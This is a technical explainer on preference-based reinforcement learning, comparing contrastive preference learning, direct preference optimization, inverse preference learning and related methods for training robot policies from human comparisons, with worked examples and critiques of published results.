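$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

Setting $v$ to 0 everywhere gives the reward in the proof by Hejna and colleagues. On a grid with 25 cells and four actions, a reward function consists of 100 numbers. The policy determines only 75 of them, because the four probabilities in each cell must sum to 1, leaving the other 25 free. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates this family of rewards and uses a least-squares rule to pick one member.

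A CPL policy therefore has many implicit rewards. This is harmless as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same. If the robot gets a different gripper, though, the best movements may change, and the old policy doesn't determine which reward the new movements should maximise. Cao and colleagues show that the best policies for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant.

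Consistency is a weak guarantee. Even an untrained network that picks actions at random satisfies it, because random behaviour is optimal under maximum entropy when all actions earn the same reward. The proof of consistency also doesn't establish Hejna and colleagues' claim that adding preference data "only improves" the implicit estimate of the person's reward. Wrong labels could make the estimate worse.

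### When CPL recovers the best policy

A separate theorem connects the learned policy to what the person wants. If CPL receives unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, and the policy network can represent any policy, it recovers $\pi^*$. The argument is short:

1. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest only when the predicted probability of each choice equals the true one. The loss itself stays above zero if people's answers are noisy, but no other predictions can lower it further.
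2. Each probability depends only on the difference between two segment scores. If the probabilities match for every pair, the learned and true scores differ by the same constant for all segments.
3. Take segments that are identical except for their last action, $a$ in state $s$. Everything before that action is the same, so $\log \hat\pi(a|s) - \log \pi^*(a|s)$ has the same value for every $a$.
4. The learned probabilities in that state are therefore the true ones times a common factor. Both sets sum to 1, so the factor is 1.

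Suppose the true probabilities of three actions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each by 1.2 would give 0.72, 0.36 and 0.12, which sum to 1.2, so no policy could have those probabilities. Some states may occur only early in a segment. Once the policy matches the true probabilities of the later actions, the same reasoning applies to the earlier ones.

The published proof instead sums the exponentials over all last actions. That step is exact only at $\gamma = 1$, the value used in all of the CPL experiments. Comparing last actions one by one works for any $\gamma$ above 0.

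The theorem relies on the identifiability result of Knox and colleagues, so it assumes unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments. On the 25-cell grid, if each move always has the same outcome, there are 1,600 different three-step segments and about 1.3 million pairs. Each pair must be compared repeatedly to estimate a probability. A robot with continuous actions has infinitely many segments. With a finite set of comparisons, many policies can fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared.

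Hejna and colleagues don't estimate how quickly CPL approaches the best policy. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an estimate for a different algorithm, which chooses pairs of actions in the same state for people to compare. The number of answers that guarantees a near-optimal policy grows with the inverse square of the permitted shortfall from the best policy, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many. Under the usual logistic choice model, the number also grows exponentially with the size of the largest advantage. This is because people almost always choose an action that is far better, so their answers contain little information about how much better it is. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the bound grows exponentially with the largest total reward instead, which is usually larger than the largest advantage.

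CPL assumes that people's choices follow the regret formula, including its particular pattern of mistakes. Even scripted labels may not follow it exactly. Hejna and colleagues tried several ways to calculate advantages from their expert agent, including $Q - V$ and $\alpha \log \pi$. These are equal in theory but produced different preferences in practice, even though the agent succeeded every time. They chose to add the total reward in a segment to the change in value from its start to its end, because this method usually agreed best with the others. CPL's central identity holds for an exactly optimal policy, and a trained network only approximates one.

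CPL assumes that the temperature $\alpha$ is known. If the learner sets $\alpha$ to half its true value and people compare the two grips in the same state, CPL will learn probabilities of 73% and 27% instead of 62% and 38%, but it will still rank the better grip first. For comparisons between different states, a wrong $\alpha$ can make it impossible for any policy to match all the choices, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The error may matter little in practice, since CPL generally performed well at every $\alpha$ that Hejna and colleagues tried on a drawer-opening task.

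Contrastive preference learning requires a known discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the last action in a 64-step clip counts about half as much as the first. If the person comparing clips weighted all steps equally, the method would attribute too much of a bad clip to its early actions. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that the person's discount factor would be hard to communicate, and suggest learning it along with the policy.

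### What is convex?

Hejna and colleagues describe the CPL loss as convex, which would mean that every local minimum is also a global one. The claim concerns a finite problem in which every log-probability $\log \pi(a|s)$ is a separately adjustable number. In each comparison, a state-action pair has weight $\gamma^t$ if it occurs in the preferred clip, $-\gamma^t$ if it occurs in the rejected clip, and 0 if it occurs in neither. The difference between the two clips' scores is $\alpha$ times the weighted sum of the log-probabilities. Training then has the form of logistic regression, whose loss is convex.

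They also call the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 convex, which is not quite right. Suppose one policy has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another has 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging their log-probabilities and converting back gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to only 0.6. The set of allowed log-probabilities is convex if the probabilities may sum to 1 or less, but not if they must sum to exactly 1.

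Neither version applies to the weights of a neural network. Changing one weight alters many log-probabilities at once, and nonlinearly, so the loss is generally not convex in the weights. Two training runs on the same comparisons can end with different policies.

### From pairs to rankings

Contrastive methods train a network to score a positive example higher than negative ones. CPL's loss is a case of noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a model by training it to distinguish real data from noise. In CPL, the preferred segment is the positive example and the rejected segment is the negative one. Unlike random noise, the rejected segments are recordings of the same robot and may contain many good actions.

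People can also rank several clips at once. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best clip, then the best of the rest, and so on. With the clips numbered from best to worst,

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \succ \dots \succ \sigma_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{S(\sigma_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{S(\sigma_j)}}.$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Suppose $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and the products of the action probabilities within each of three clips are 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. The chance of ranking the clips in that order is $(0.20/0.30) \times (0.06/0.10)$, or 0.4. With two clips, the loss reduces to the ordinary CPL loss. Each factor's term in the loss has the form of InfoNCE, a contrastive loss from representation learning, with all the lower-ranked clips as negatives.

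### More comparisons per segment

CPL benefits when each segment appears in many comparisons. Hejna and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16 for 5,000 segments of simulated robot-arm behaviour, raising the total from 10,000 to 80,000. CPL improved on five of the six tasks, all except the one in which the arm slides a plate.

The loss may explain why. If a mediocre clip appears in only one comparison and beats a terrible one, CPL raises the probability of all its actions. If the clip also loses to better ones, those comparisons lower the probability of its actions, and the net change better reflects how good the clip is. Hejna and colleagues give a similar explanation, that denser comparisons are likely to contain more informative pairs of positive and negative examples.

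P-IQL gained less from the extra comparisons and sometimes did worse. On a door-opening task, the final loss of its reward model was close to zero with 2 comparisons per segment but about 0.16 with 16, so the model was probably underfitting the larger set. Hejna and colleagues had tuned both methods on 10,000 comparisons and didn't retune them when they added more. This is therefore good evidence that CPL needed less retuning, but weaker evidence that P-IQL can't use dense comparisons.

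The main experiments used two kinds of dataset. The sparse kind had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment appearing once. The dense kind had 2,500 segments, but the script compared every pair, which gives about 3.1 million comparisons. The dense datasets covered fewer states and actions but provided more information about each segment.

Dense labels also reduce the computation needed per comparison during training. Once the policy has scored every segment in a batch, the loss can include every pair of segments. A batch of 64 segments contains 2,016 pairs but needs only 64 scores. Hejna and colleagues used this in their experiments with camera images and saw a slight improvement on some tasks.

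People can't label millions of pairs as a script can. Christiano and colleagues reported that people took three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, 80,000 comparisons would take one person 67 to 111 hours. Sorting reduces the work, because if A beats B and B beats C, nobody needs to compare A with C. A complete ranking of 2,500 segments then takes roughly 28,000 comparisons instead of 3.1 million. This works only if people's answers are consistent, and a mistake early in the sorting can misplace a segment relative to hundreds of others.

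## Does direct preference optimization carry over from text to control?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains language models on people's choices between two answers. Like contrastive preference learning (CPL), it needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, and the two methods' losses look almost the same. But the derivation of DPO assumes that both options in a comparison start from the same place, which is usually not true of robot recordings.

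### One prompt, two answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the two-stage method for language models. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two complete answers, and picks one. A reward model $r(x,y)$ learns from such choices to score any answer $y$, and reinforcement learning then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

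The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the language model as it was before preference training. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the new policy to it. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by $e^r$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. These add up to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing by $Z$ gives new probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. For a real language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many answers to compute it.

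DPO never computes it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the true reward, and 1.03 is $\log Z$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. With a trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, and $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

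$$L(\pi) = -\log \text{logistic}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),$$

where $\text{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training normally starts from the reference policy, so both log-ratios are 0 and the first prediction for every pair is 50%. Each step then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, although both can fall during training. The push is stronger the more the current policy's implicit reward favours the wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

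The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can fit. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy, so learning either one is enough. On language models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this. It matched or improved on PPO's answers in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

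### From whole answers to single steps

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, but a robot acts step by step. A language model also works in steps, producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) worked out what DPO learns at the token level. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The outcome is certain, because the new state is always the old text with that token added.

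Under the penalised objective, the best policy satisfies the following equation at every step:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage: the immediate reward plus the change in value. Adding up the steps of a segment $\sigma$ cancels the values in the middle, as in the regret formula, and leaves

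$$R(\sigma) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} + V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - V^*(s_{\text{end}}).$$

Two answers to the same prompt have the same start value, and their end values are both 0 because no reward follows a finished answer. All the values therefore cancel in the comparison, even if the answers differ in length.

Only the sum of the log-ratios, here called the policy terms, remains. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this sum equals the log-ratio of the whole answer. The loss is therefore the same as before. With this derivation, each token's log-ratio can also be interpreted as an estimate of that token's advantage, although people judged only whole answers.

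Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this in 2024 with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. A DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters gave the wrong tokens low implicit rewards, while the rewards for other tokens changed little. The equivalent for a robot would be finding the fumble in a clip using only a label for the whole clip. However, the evidence is only a few hand-made examples, and the researchers call it qualitative.

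They also warn that reading a language model's outputs as $Q$-values does not generally work in continuous spaces. Their proof that each reward function has exactly one matching $Q$-function relies on text never returning to an earlier state, but a gripper can easily return to one. The values still cancel when actions are continuous or states repeat, as long as each action's outcome is certain.

### What robot recordings leave over

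If clips A and B come from the middle of longer recordings and people judge them by partial return, the log-odds of preferring A are

$$\text{difference in policy terms} + \big[V^*(s^A_{\text{start}}) - V^*(s^B_{\text{start}})\big] - \big[V^*(s^A_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s^B_{\text{end}})\big].$$

The DPO loss contains only the first part. The rest is harmless for text but can be large for robots.

Suppose two clips start in different states. Clip A begins with the gripper at the drawer handle, and clip B begins with it across the table. Both clips run until the task ends, so their end values are 0. The start values are 5 and 2, $\beta$ is 1, and the policy terms are equal because the robot acted equally well in both. The true log-odds are 3, so people pick A about 95% of the time, but the DPO loss gives 50%. Training can close this gap only by changing the probabilities of actions. In 30-step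 clips, it could make each action in A about 10% more likely relative to the matching action in B. The robot would then learn to avoid good movements because they were recorded far from the handle.

**Clips that stop midway.** The corridor robot's two clips start in the same cell, but one moves towards the goal and the other moves away from it. Their partial returns are equal, so people who judge by partial return would choose each clip equally often. The DPO loss has no term for the value of the state where a clip ends, so it does not account for the progress made in one clip and lost in the other. The policy that best fits these choices therefore favours neither direction more than the reference policy does.

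**Chance.** If outcomes are random, the advantage contains the average value of the next state, but the recording contains just one outcome. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) isolates the difference as an extra term in the return:

$$\sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

Suppose a grasp succeeds half the time, and that success leads to a state worth 8 and failure to a state worth 2. The average is 5, so luck adds 3 to a clip where the grasp succeeds and subtracts 3 from a clip where it fails. If everything else is equal, people who judge by return will prefer the successful clip more than 99% of the time, although the robot made the same decision in both. The DPO loss then credits the successful clip's other actions with the result.

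Small amounts of luck also add up. The same work shows that, with a probability of at least 90%, the total is at most four times the square root of the summed variances. With a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of 64 steps, this bound is 3.2, about as large as the gap in the first example.

That work was about language models that write code to solve mathematics problems. The code fully determines its output, so the chance term is zero and the multi-step DPO loss is valid. For random environments, the suggested remedy is to train a value network, estimate the missing term and subtract it as a margin. This brings back much of what direct methods were meant to remove, and *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* acknowledges that it blurs the line between direct methods and reinforcement learning. When a person rates single answers instead of comparing two, the method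 also has to learn the value explicitly because, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out, there is no second answer to cancel it.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) changes the penalty instead. It penalises deviations in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, which makes the normalising term the same for every state. The term still doesn't cancel directly between trajectories of different lengths, so the method also adjusts for length. The resulting loss gives step $t$ of a $T$-step trajectory the weight

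$$\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 64$, the first step has a weight of 1, the middle step about 0.42 and the last step about 0.01. CPL with the same discount factor would give the last step about half the weight of the first. A robot's success often depends on its last few movements, such as closing the gripper, so a loss that gives them almost no weight could be a poor fit.

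### The same formula under regret

The regret model needs none of these corrections. Each optimal advantage in a clip's score equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at that step, so the score contains only policy terms, wherever the clip starts or stops. Random outcomes add no term either, because an advantage depends on an action's average outcome.

In the drawer example, people who judge by regret would choose each clip half the time, as the loss assumes. In the corridor example, they would prefer the steps towards the goal. The formula is the same in both cases, and whether it suits robot clips depends on how people judge them.

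In the driving game, people's choices fell between the two models. They gave nearly full weight to the end state's value but only about half to the start state's. If those weights applied to the drawer clips on the same scale, people would pick A about 80% of the time. This rough illustration suggests that regret may work better for clips that stop midway than for clips that start in different places.

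Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as a special case of CPL in which each segment is a single step, both segments start in the same state, and the task ends after that step. Because there is no next state, the optimal advantage is $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The state value is the same for both segments and cancels, which leaves a Bradley–Terry comparison of two rewards. Adding a penalty for deviating from a reference policy then gives the DPO loss.

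In the other direction, CPL with a reference policy gives a clip the score

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Hejna and colleagues describe this method as essentially a multi-step generalisation of DPO. When $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$, its loss for two complete answers to the same prompt is identical to DPO's.

The version with a reference policy assumes that people judge actions against the best behaviour that stays close to the reference. Hejna and colleagues suggest people might do this if they see only a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine much beyond them. In their robot-arm experiments, they trained the reference policy by behaviour cloning. The labels followed ordinary maximum-entropy advantages, so they didn't match the assumption, but the method still worked in many settings. Their main version of CPL nevertheless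 has no reference policy.

### Creating pairs that share a state

Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, apply the original one-step form of DPO to robots by creating the missing half of each pair. They start with a policy that earns high rewards but breaks a safety limit, such as a maximum speed. They then fine-tune it on 100 safe and 20 unsafe recordings:

1. Take a state and its action from a recording.
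2. Sample another action from the current policy in the same state.
3. If the recording is safe, treat the recorded action as the preferred one. If it is unsafe, treat the sampled action as the preferred one.
4. Apply the DPO loss to the pair. For safe recordings, also raise the probability of the recorded action, as in behaviour cloning.

The two actions share a state, so the state's value cancels and the loss compares their $Q$-values. This comparison would be exact if someone had judged both actions along with their consequences. But the label applies to a whole recording, and nobody observed what the action sampled from the policy would have led to. A safe recording can contain a risky movement, and the sampled action may be just as safe as the recorded one.

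Verma and colleagues measured the share of pairs with contradictory cost labels during the first 200,000 training steps. It fell from about 70% to 62% for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and from 54% to 38% for a simulated walker. They also tried taking the second action from the most similar state in the opposite set of recordings, and sampling it from the policy only when they found no match. With this method, 75% of HalfCheetah pairs and 60% of walker pairs had contradictory labels.

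PREFINE was tested on 12 tasks from DSRL, a collection of recordings for safe offline learning. A normalised cost below 1 counts as safe. The rewards below are averages of the published scores for the 12 tasks.

| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0 of 12 | 0.87 |
| PREFINE | 11 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour cloning on the safe recordings | 6 of 12 | 0.57 |
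| SafeDICE (imitation that matches safe behaviour) | 10 of 12 | 0.54 |
| Preference learning without the imitation term | 7 of 12 | 0.44 |
| CPQ (Q-learning that penalises unsafe actions) | 10 of 12 | 0.15 |

PREFINE has the best combination of safety and reward in this comparison. But Verma and colleagues' claim that it maintains expert-level performance is too strong, since the average reward fell by about a quarter. In one task, where a ball has to run within its limits, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

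The advantage over imitation also comes from only some of the tasks. On the seven tasks from Safety Gym, PREFINE stayed within the limit on all seven, while behaviour cloning did so on two. The preference loss added little on the five tasks from Bullet Gym, where both methods stayed within the limit on four and average rewards were 0.64 for behaviour cloning and 0.63 for PREFINE.

The method also depends on imitation. When Verma and colleagues removed that term, costs fell further, but the reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps. PREFINE took about 1.5 hours on a walking task on which SafeDICE and CPQ took more than 10. The researchers created the labels without human judges by sorting the recordings by their true costs and choosing safe ones that also had high rewards, so the labels were probably cleaner than a person's would be.

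### Preferences plus safety labels

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* keeps whole segments and uses CPL with a reference policy. Its method, PreSa, learns from two kinds of labels: which of two segments does the task better, and whether each segment is safe. The safety part takes a segment's summed log-ratios, subtracts the average over all segments, and converts the result into a probability that the segment is safe. Training minimises the preference loss while requiring the average probability of the correct safety label to reach a set threshold. A multiplier increases the weight of the safety part whenever that average is below the threshold.

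The researchers generated 10,000 comparisons per task from DSRL recordings. In their main results, PreSa stayed within the cost limit on 14 of 17 tasks, compared with 4 for a two-stage method that first learned reward and cost models. But PreSa's average reward was lower, at 0.24 against 0.33, so part of its safety came from more cautious behaviour.

The labels in this experiment don't match the loss. CPL assumes that people compare segments by regret, but the script compared them by total reward. The researchers justify this by noting that the reward and the optimal advantage lead to the same best policy. But the two can still rank a pair of segments differently, as the drawer example showed.

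The safety labels have a similar problem because they depend on the costs within a segment. If a car is already going too fast when a segment begins, braking as hard as it can is the right decision. But the segment's costs may still exceed the limit, and if they do, the segment is labeled unsafe and the loss makes braking less likely. Training may correct this if there are enough segments in which failing to brake leads to even higher costs, but the loss has no term for how dangerous the starting state was.

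PreSa also used human labels for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People judged 85% of PreSa's driving to be safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on a single overall preference and 63% for the two-stage method. PreSa also scored slightly higher on completing the task. These results suggest that asking about safety separately helps, but the evaluation used only 10 trajectories per method across three training runs.

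### Actions as tokens

DPO seems to fit best with vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output robot actions. OpenVLA, an open-source example, divides each dimension of an action into 256 bins and outputs the bin numbers as tokens. It can therefore calculate the probability of an action just as a language model calculates the probability of a word. But the value terms remain a problem, because the next camera image depends on the physical world as well as the tokens.

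In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with PPO on OpenVLA in a simulated pick-and-place task and found that PPO did better. They note that it is difficult to obtain contrasting robot trajectories from the same initial state. They inferred preferences from a sparse reward for completing stages of the task, and suspect that this made many trajectories hard to tell apart. They also attribute DPO's weaker performance to the difference between the fixed training data and the situations the robot encountered when it acted.

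This is weak evidence against DPO's loss in particular, because PPO collected new experience throughout training while DPO learned from a fixed dataset, and each method had only two training runs. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler reward than the DPO implementation they followed, to keep the comparison with PPO fair. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the data would require a version of PPO limited to recorded data, or a version of DPO with fresh comparisons.

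Other robot versions of DPO handle the missing shared state differently. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) describes GRAPE, which applies DPO to partial trajectories of vision-language-action models, so the values at the cut-off points matter. For diffusion policies, *RoDiF* (2026) assumes that each action in a preferred trajectory is probably better than the rejected trajectory's action at the same step, even though the robot may be in a different state by then. *NeurRAFT* (2026), which trains a flow-based motion planner, creates preferences between the planner's own samples by measuring their clearance from obstacles, so it needs no human labels or further robot trials. This works only because a formula can score clearance, and human comparisons are most useful when no such formula exists.

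## How else can the reward network be removed?

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) has no terms for the values of the states where a robot clip starts and ends. Inverse preference learning (IPL) has those terms because it keeps the value functions of ordinary reinforcement learning and drops only the reward network. Other methods drop the value functions too. Some compare the policy's actions with the recorded ones, and others search for a short code that represents the preferred behaviour.

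### Working backwards from Q to the reward

In a two-stage method, the reward model supplies $r$ and the algorithm then solves this equation for $Q$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Hejna and Sadigh turn the equation round, so that $Q$ supplies the reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Suppose pulling the drawer handle has a $Q$ of 5 and leads to a state with a value of 4. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the implicit reward for pulling is $5 - 3.6 = 1.4$.

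For a fixed policy, each $Q$-function implies exactly one reward function, and each reward function exactly one $Q$-function. In a finite problem, $Q$ and $r$ are lists of numbers with one entry per state-action pair. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to the next under the policy. The equation becomes $r = (I - \gamma P)Q$, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, it has the unique solution

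$$Q = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots$$

$Q$ is defined as the discounted sum of future rewards, so a network that has learned $Q$ and $V$ already contains the reward. A separate reward network would duplicate that information.

IPL puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of preferring clip A are the sum of $r_Q$ over clip A minus the sum over clip B, and training adjusts $Q$ until these log-odds fit people's choices.

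The connection with the earlier methods becomes clear if each $Q$ is split into an advantage and a state value. With $\gamma = 1$ and certain outcomes, the values in the middle of a clip cancel, and its total implicit reward is

$$\sum_t A(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{start}}) - V(s_{\text{end}}).$$

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses the sum of advantages as its score. DPO leaves out the two value terms. When people prefer a drawer clip only because the robot started closer to the handle, IPL can attribute the preference to $V$ rather than to the actions.

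In return, IPL has to learn $V$ by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. IPL also keeps the partial-return model of preferences. If people judge by regret instead, IPL fits an advantage and uses it as a reward, as other methods based on partial return do.

### A reward that moves during training

The formula for $r_Q$ holds for any policy, including a bad one, so a $Q$-function could match every human choice and still describe a policy that behaves poorly. To avoid this, $V$ has to be the value of the best behaviour, which depends on a $Q$-function that is still changing. IPL therefore alternates between adjusting $Q$ to fit the comparisons while $V$ stays fixed and moving $V$ towards the value of the best actions under the new $Q$.

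Suppose an update raises the value of the state after the pull from 4 to 4.5. The implicit reward for pulling falls to $5 - 4.05 = 0.95$, even though no label has changed. If the reward still has to be 1.4 to fit the comparisons, the next update has to raise $Q$ to 5.45.

Repeated updates of $Q$ and $V$ spread value backwards through time. Suppose a state has a single action that leads back to the same state, the comparisons fix its reward at 1.4, and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting from $V = 4$, the successive values of $Q$ are 5, 5.9 and 6.71. The correct value is $1.4/(1-0.9) = 14$, and the gap shrinks by 10% in each round.

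P-IQL keeps its reward model fixed while $Q$ and $V$ converge, but in IPL the implicit reward and the policy both change during training, which Hejna and Sadigh call a core limitation. On some datasets IPL's training was less stable, and its performance often peaked before the end.

Comparisons of equal-length clips also leave the rewards undetermined up to an added constant. At $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices but raises every $Q$-value by 10, so $Q$ could grow indefinitely. IPL therefore adds a penalty $\lambda\, r_Q(s,a)^2$ to keep implicit rewards near zero. Without it, scores fell on all eight datasets that Hejna and Sadigh tested.

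The penalty has another effect that is easy to miss. For recordings that nobody has compared, it is the entire loss for $Q$:

$$\lambda\,\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

This is the usual Q-learning squared error with the reward set to zero. It passes value along the unlabelled recordings, but it also pulls their rewards towards zero. P-IQL instead uses the reward model to score each unlabelled step.

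### The algorithm in two versions

IPL can use the value update of almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. Hejna and Sadigh give one version based on extreme Q-learning (XQL) and another based on implicit Q-learning (IQL):

```
repeat:
    draw comparisons, and single steps (s, a, s') from unlabelled data
    for every step drawn:  r_Q = Q(s, a) − γ · V(s')
    for each comparison:
        p = 1 / (1 + exp(sum of r_Q in rejected clip
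                         − sum of r_Q in preferred clip))
    adjust Q to lower  average of (−log p)  +  λ · average of r_Q²
    adjust V to lower the average of
        XQL:  exp(z) − z − 1,  where z = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α
        IQL:  w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²,
              where w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), otherwise 1 − τ
train π to imitate recorded actions, weighted by
        XQL:  exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)
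        IQL:  exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)))
```

XQL maximises reward minus a penalty for deviating from the behaviour policy $\mu$, the policy that produced the data. The value of a state under this objective is a soft maximum over recorded actions:

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\big].$$

Minimizing the exponential loss gives this value without a model of $\mu$. The average loss is lowest when the average of $e^{(Q-V)/\alpha}$ equals 1, which is the same equation rearranged.

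Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a $Q$ of 0 and half have a $Q$ of 10. XQL sets $V$ to about 8.6 at $\alpha = 2$, which Hejna and Sadigh used for walking and hopping. At $\alpha = 5$, which they used for robot arms, it sets $V$ to about 7.2. IQL gives 7 at their setting of $\tau = 0.7$. All three are above the plain average of 5, and neither method has to guess the $Q$ of actions outside the data.

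Hejna and Sadigh ran their main experiments with the IQL version so they could give IPL and P-IQL the same settings. They also built a smaller version on advantage-weighted actor-critic, another offline algorithm. It uses the $Q$-value of the policy's own action in place of a separate network for $V$.

The human labels train only the preference part of the loss, while $V$ and the policy learn from all the recordings. In the locomotion experiments, each batch contained 8 comparisons and 256 unlabelled steps. The researchers cut 64-step pieces at random from the 100-step clips that people had compared. This gets more training examples from a few hundred labels, but it assumes that a preference for a whole clip also holds for each piece. If the robot fumbled only in the last 20 steps, many pieces will have a label based on a fumble they don't include.

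Removing the reward network saves memory, but only about one fifth of the parameters: IPL had about 279,000 and the matching two-stage method about 348,000. The reduction in tuning is probably more useful, since $\lambda$ replaces the reward network's size, learning rate and stopping rule.

Chance outcomes cause trouble for IPL as they do for DPO, because a recording shows one next state instead of the average. The grasp in the earlier example leads equally often to a state worth 8 or a state worth 2. If it earns no immediate reward, the correct $Q$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 4.5. Calculated from a single recording, the implicit reward is −2.7 when the grasp succeeds and 2.7 when it fails, although the true reward is 0 both times. A reward network that takes only the state and action as input would give the grasp the same score in both clips. This difference matters little in simulators where outcomes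 are nearly certain, but it matters more on real robots, whose grippers can slip.

### What IPL converges to

Hejna and Sadigh prove that, in a finite problem, IPL finds the best policy for the reward function $r^*$ that best fits the comparisons once the penalty is included. The penalty makes $r^*$ unique. For any $V$, some $Q$-function implies exactly $r^*$, so fitting $Q$ to the comparisons finds that $Q$-function. Updating $V$ then improves the policy, and refitting $Q$ recovers the same $r^*$ under the better policy. Repeating these two steps is therefore equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed reward, even though no network stores that reward.

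The proof requires the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm to converge by itself and the penalty to cover every possible state and action. In practice, the penalty covers only recorded states and actions.

A two-stage method with the same penalty on its reward model would fit the same $r^*$ and end with the same policy. The theorem therefore implies that IPL loses nothing, but gives no reason to expect the robot to behave better. If IPL does better in an experiment, the cause must be in training, for instance errors that build up between separately trained networks.

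DPO is a special case of IPL as well as of CPL. In a one-step task where both clips start in the same state, the XQL version of IPL reduces to the DPO loss. CPL reduces to the same loss because partial return and regret differ only by that state's value, which cancels when the clips are compared.

### Measuring the distance to a clip

Direct preference-based policy optimization (DPPO), the method of An and colleagues, uses no reward function, $Q$ or $V$. It assumes that a good policy acts more like the preferred clip than like the rejected one. Wilson and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2012, but their method needed both clips to start in the same state, whereas DPPO accepts any pair of recorded clips.

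For a segment $\sigma$ with $T$ steps, the distance from the policy is

$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\big[\lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert\big].$$

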